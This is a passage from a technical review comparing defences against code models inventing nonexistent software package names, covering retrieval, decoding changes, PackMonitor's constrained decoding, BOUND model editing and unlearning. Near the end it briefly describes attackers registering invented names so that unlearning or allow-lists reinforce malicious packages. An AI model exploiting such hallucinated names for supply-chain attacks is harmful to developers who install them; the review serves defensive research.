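| ALCD | 28% | 29% | 39% | 39% | 33.8% |
| DoLa | 32% | 35% | 47% | 38% | 38.0% |

According to the paper's summary, retrieval lowered the rate in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but in the detailed results it lowered the rate in 24 and gave the lowest rate of any defence in 19.

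The results behind these averages differ widely between models. Greedy decoding cut the rate from 47% to 23% for the smallest Qwen model but raised it from 39% to 52% for the smallest DeepSeek model. The published greedy rates for two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, match the ordinary rates to the decimal in all four languages. The ordinary settings involve random choices, so eight exact matches suggest a reporting error.

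Nudging failed badly on the two DeepSeek models. On the other six it averaged 17.1%, about the same as retrieval's 17.3%. But the helper was the largest model in each family, so the smaller models' results may only reflect the larger model's knowledge. Nudging also made the models name far fewer packages, 78% fewer in Python. Greedy decoding cut the number by 40% and retrieval by 25%.

### Why retrieval backfired in JavaScript

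Retrieval raised the rate for seven of the eight models in JavaScript and for Mistral 7B in Rust. Djire and colleagues did not establish why, but they suggest that the npm search index or the search settings may be the cause.

Retrieval raised the smaller Gemma model's JavaScript rate from 34% to 61% but slightly lowered the larger one's, from 14.6% to 12.0%. How a model uses the retrieved names must therefore matter, as well as the quality of the index. Small models may miscopy npm's longer names, some of which include an owner's prefix. Comparing the invented names with the retrieved ones would test this.

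The gains in the other three languages may also be larger than a developer would see. The tasks came from descriptions of popular packages, which makes the right package unusually easy to find by searching descriptions. Zheng and colleagues' study of Rust also added five retrieved packages to the prompt, but it searched only the 10,000 most downloaded packages and asked for code instead of a list. The average rate for three models fell only from 20.4% to 19.6%. Almost half of the errors in that study were module names, which a list of real packages does little to prevent.

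### Correcting for standard library modules

Djire and colleagues added each language's standard library modules, such as `json`, to the list of valid names so that these would not be counted as invented packages.

The correction changes how the defences compare. Retrieval lowers the Python rate by 13 percentage points after the correction, from 24.7% to 11.5%, compared with 18 points before the correction, from 32.3% to 14.3%. (These figures pool all mentions, so they differ slightly from the averages in the table.) The drop shrinks because a model that sees a list of PyPI packages names fewer standard modules, which the uncorrected count includes as inventions. The correction also puts self-refinement slightly ahead of greedy decoding in Python, instead of slightly behind.

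The correction suits import statements better than install commands. A program can import `json`, but a developer who tries to install it from PyPI will get an error.

### Measuring whether the names were useful

A defence can lower the rate of invented names by making a model say less, so Djire and colleagues also scored usefulness. For each task, they made a reference list from the package behind the task and the packages with the most similar descriptions. Precision is the share of the model's names that are on this list, and recall is the share of the list that the model named. The score combines the two:

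usefulness = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a model names four packages and one of them is on a reference list of two, precision is 25%, recall is 50% and usefulness is 33%. An empty answer scores zero.

When the list contained only the original package, average precision was 13% and average recall was 23%. About 70% of the names were real, so more than half of the names were real packages other than the original. Many of these may have been reasonable, because a task can have several solutions or need supporting packages. The score therefore can't measure how often the models chose a real but wrong package. Extending the list to ten packages cut recall to 2.7%, mainly because the models name only a few packages per task.

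The researchers also tried a reference list of the packages the same model used when it wrote code for the task. The average score rose to 21%, but this version rewards consistency, so a model that recommends an unsuitable package and then uses it in its code scores well.

Greedy decoding scored highest for usefulness with every version of the list, and the researchers judge it the best balance between reducing invented names and producing useful ones. But they appear not to have scored retrieval for usefulness, so the ranking covers only the other defences.

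In a further test, the models wrote complete programs. Self-refinement increased the number of both real and invented packages. Several of the methods that change token choices also caused syntax errors. With nudging, the checking software could not read 29% of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's Rust programs.

### Requests that already contain a false name

The same researchers put nonexistent package names into 4,000 requests. The average rate of invented names was 73% without a defence, 59% with retrieval and 60% with self-refinement. Retrieval worked better for the weaker models and self-refinement for the stronger ones. In the best result, retrieval cut the larger Gemma model's rate in Python from 77% to 11%.

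Methods that only change how the model picks tokens were unreliable here. They add no evidence about which packages exist, and the false name in the prompt makes the model more likely to repeat it.

### Blocking invented names after an install command

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, apply constrained decoding only where a model is about to name a package to install. Their software works in four steps:

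1. It follows the reply as the model writes it and waits for a code block to open.
2. Inside the block, it leaves ordinary lines of code alone.
3. When a line starts with `pip install`, it blocks every token that can't continue one of 706,618 names on PyPI.
4. It allows a space or a line break only after a complete name. A space can start another package name, and a line break ends the constraint.

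The researchers tested five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each test used 1,000 varied programming tasks, which another model wrote to provoke invented names. Without a defence, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B invented 8.4% of the packages it named. Retrieval lowered this to 5.8%, self-refinement to 7.6% and the two together to 6.2%. PackMonitor lowered it to zero for this model and the other four.

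*PackMonitor* also compares its software with fine-tuned models that Spracklen and colleagues released, using the prompts from the 2024 package study. Fine-tuning cut DeepSeek-Coder's rate from 16.1% to 2.7% and CodeLlama's from 26.3% to 10.3%, while PackMonitor again reached zero. Fine-tuning also made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek-Coder's score on HumanEval, a standard coding test, fell from 72.6% to 45.7%.

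PackMonitor left the HumanEval scores unchanged, but that test asks for short functions rather than install commands, so the constraint probably never switched on.

The constraint added 0.06 to 0.58 seconds per reply, an increase of 7% to 28%. Converting the PyPI list into a searchable form takes 4.4 seconds, so the software does this once and stores the result.

CodeLlama had the largest delay and named 51% more packages with PackMonitor than without it. The other four models named 2% to 11% fewer. The researchers treat these totals as evidence that PackMonitor doesn't suppress recommendations, but they did not check whether the packages suited the tasks, so CodeLlama's extra names could be useful packages or poor substitutes.

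Their own example shows how a substitute could arise. A model asked to install Protocol Buffers, a data format from Google, may write `google-protobuf`, which is not in their list, instead of the correct package, `protobuf`. Once the model has written `google-`, the constraint allows only other packages that start that way.

The guarantee is also limited to `pip install` lines in chat replies. It does not cover import statements, lists of requirements or the other files through which an agent can add a package. A company could replace the PyPI list with its own allow-list, but it would still need a control outside the model for the other ways of adding packages.

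### Editing a small part of the model

Other defences change the model itself, so it needs no registry while it writes. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called BOUND. It finds the five parts of the model that most influence whether it prefers invented names to real ones, then adds a small set of trainable numbers to those parts, leaving the original numbers unchanged. Training raises the probability of real names, lowers that of invented ones, and penalises other changes in behaviour.

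Researchers tested three open-weight models on Python prompts that had produced an invented name in more than half of five attempts. They trained on 50 prompts at a time and tested on several hundred others. On the new prompts, the average share of invented names fell from 44.2% to 15.3%.

The benefit was smaller when the task changed. The error rate fell from 33.4% to 22.0% when the models wrote `pip install` commands, but only from 26.2% to 22.8% when they wrote code. HumanEval scores changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Finding and training the right parts of the model took under two minutes, and the added parameters take up 731 kilobytes.

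Liu, Zhao and colleagues also counted how many answers contained at least one real package, which revealed defences that reduce invented names by stopping the model from naming packages. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same 50 prompts, Llama 3.1 produced no invented names in install commands, but it produced no real ones either. When the researchers removed the part of BOUND's training that rewards real names, the share of answers with a real package fell from 82% to 15%.

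BOUND raised that share from 80.5% to 82.3% on average, but lowered it from 80% to 74% for Qwen3. Here, a package counts as real if it exists, even if it doesn't fit the task.

### Unlearning invented names

*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) retrains the whole model on its own mistakes. The model writes code for a task and lists the packages it needs, and software looks up each name in a copy of PyPI. Training then reinforces the real names, suppresses the invented ones and keeps the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before. Once the model stops inventing names for a prompt, or after five rounds, it rewords the prompt and the process continues.

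The rate fell from 21.2% to 2.6% for a DeepSeek-Coder model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.8% to 6.1% for one with 16 billion. The training used 20 prompts that the researchers chose because they produced many invented names. The 40 test prompts reworded the same 20 tasks, so the results show that the effect holds when the wording changes but don't show whether it extends to new tasks.

The smaller model's average score on four coding tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. A simpler method, which only trains the model to avoid invented names, left the larger model's coding score unchanged but reduced its rate of invented names only to 13.8%.

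A real name can replace an invented one without being a good choice. For a high-performance web framework that supports two standards, WSGI and ASGI, the model at first suggested the nonexistent packages `wsgi` and `asgi`. After training, it strongly preferred `uvicorn`, a widely used ASGI server, and `wsgiref`, a basic WSGI tool that comes with Python. `wsgiref` is a doubtful recommendation for a fast framework because it is so basic.

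### When the registry changes

PackMonitor can account for new packages as soon as someone updates its list, but an edited or retrained model keeps what it learned from an old copy of the registry. If a developer later publishes a useful package under a name that training suppressed, the model will still tend to avoid it. Neither study tested its changed models against a later version of PyPI.

Unlearning also relies on registry lookups, so it would reinforce any invented name that an attacker had already registered. *LLM Ghostbusters* warns that nothing in the process would reveal this, and recommends first checking the copy of the registry for such packages. PackMonitor would likewise permit any malicious package on its list.

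BOUND has some protection against attackers who register invented package names, because it counts a package as real only if it had a release before the model's training data ended. It treats any package first released after that date as invented, including legitimate ones, so it is better suited to established packages than to new ones.

### The results side by side

The table gives averages over the models in each test. An empty cell means the study did not measure that outcome. Each group of rows uses the same models and prompts.

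| Test | Defence | Invented names, per mention | Wrong-but-real choices | No real package named | Added time per reply | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djire and colleagues, 8 models, 4 languages | None | 29.7% | | | | |
| | Retrieval | 18.1% | | | | prompt |
| | Self-refinement | 25.6% | | | | prompt |
| | Greedy decoding | 25.6% | | | | temperature setting |
| | Nudging | 26.5% | | | | token probabilities |
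| | Contrastive decoding | 29.8% | | | | token probabilities |
| | ALCD | 33.8% | | | | internal layers |
| | DoLa | 38.0% | | | | internal layers |
| *PackMonitor*, 5 models, Python | None | 5.7% | | | | |
| | Retrieval | 5.0% | | | 0.6 s | prompt |
| | Self-refinement | 4.3% | | | 0.7 s | prompt |
| | Both | 3.8% | | | 1.3 s | prompt |
| | PackMonitor | 0% | | | 0.3 s | token probabilities |
| *PackMonitor*, 2 models, 2024 prompts | None | 21.2% | | | | |
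| | Fine-tuning | 6.5% | | | | all parameters |
| | PackMonitor | 0% | | | | token probabilities |
| Zheng and colleagues, 3 models, Rust | None | 20.4% | | | | |
| | Retrieval | 19.6% | | | | prompt |
| | Self-refinement | 17.8% | | | | prompt |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 3 models, difficult Python prompts | None | 44.2% | | 19.5% | | |
| | Fine-tuning | 27.5% | | 21.1% | | all parameters |
| | BOUND | 15.3% | | 17.7% | | some parameters |
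| *LLM Ghostbusters*, 2 models, difficult Python prompts | None | 24.5% | | | | |
| | Unlearning | 4.3% | | | | all parameters |

The column for wrong-but-real choices is empty because no study measured them directly. The next column is the closest measure of how often a model gave no answer, but it also counts answers that contained only invented names.

The defences can be compared fairly only within a group. Without any defence, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B invented 8.4% of names on the tasks in *PackMonitor*, 12.6% on the Python tasks of Djire and colleagues, 16.1% on the 2024 prompts, and 44.1% on the prompts that Liu, Zhao and colleagues chose because they caused errors. The same model's rate varies about fivefold with the prompts and the way researchers collect the names, so the table can't show whether unlearning, with a final rate of 4.3%, works better than BOUND, with 15.3%.

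PackMonitor's zero is an exception, because it follows from the method and doesn't depend on the prompts. It should hold for any model whose token probabilities PackMonitor can control, but only for install commands that it recognises. Developers who use a commercial model over the internet usually don't have that control, so they must rely on retrieval, self-refinement and checks after the model has answered.
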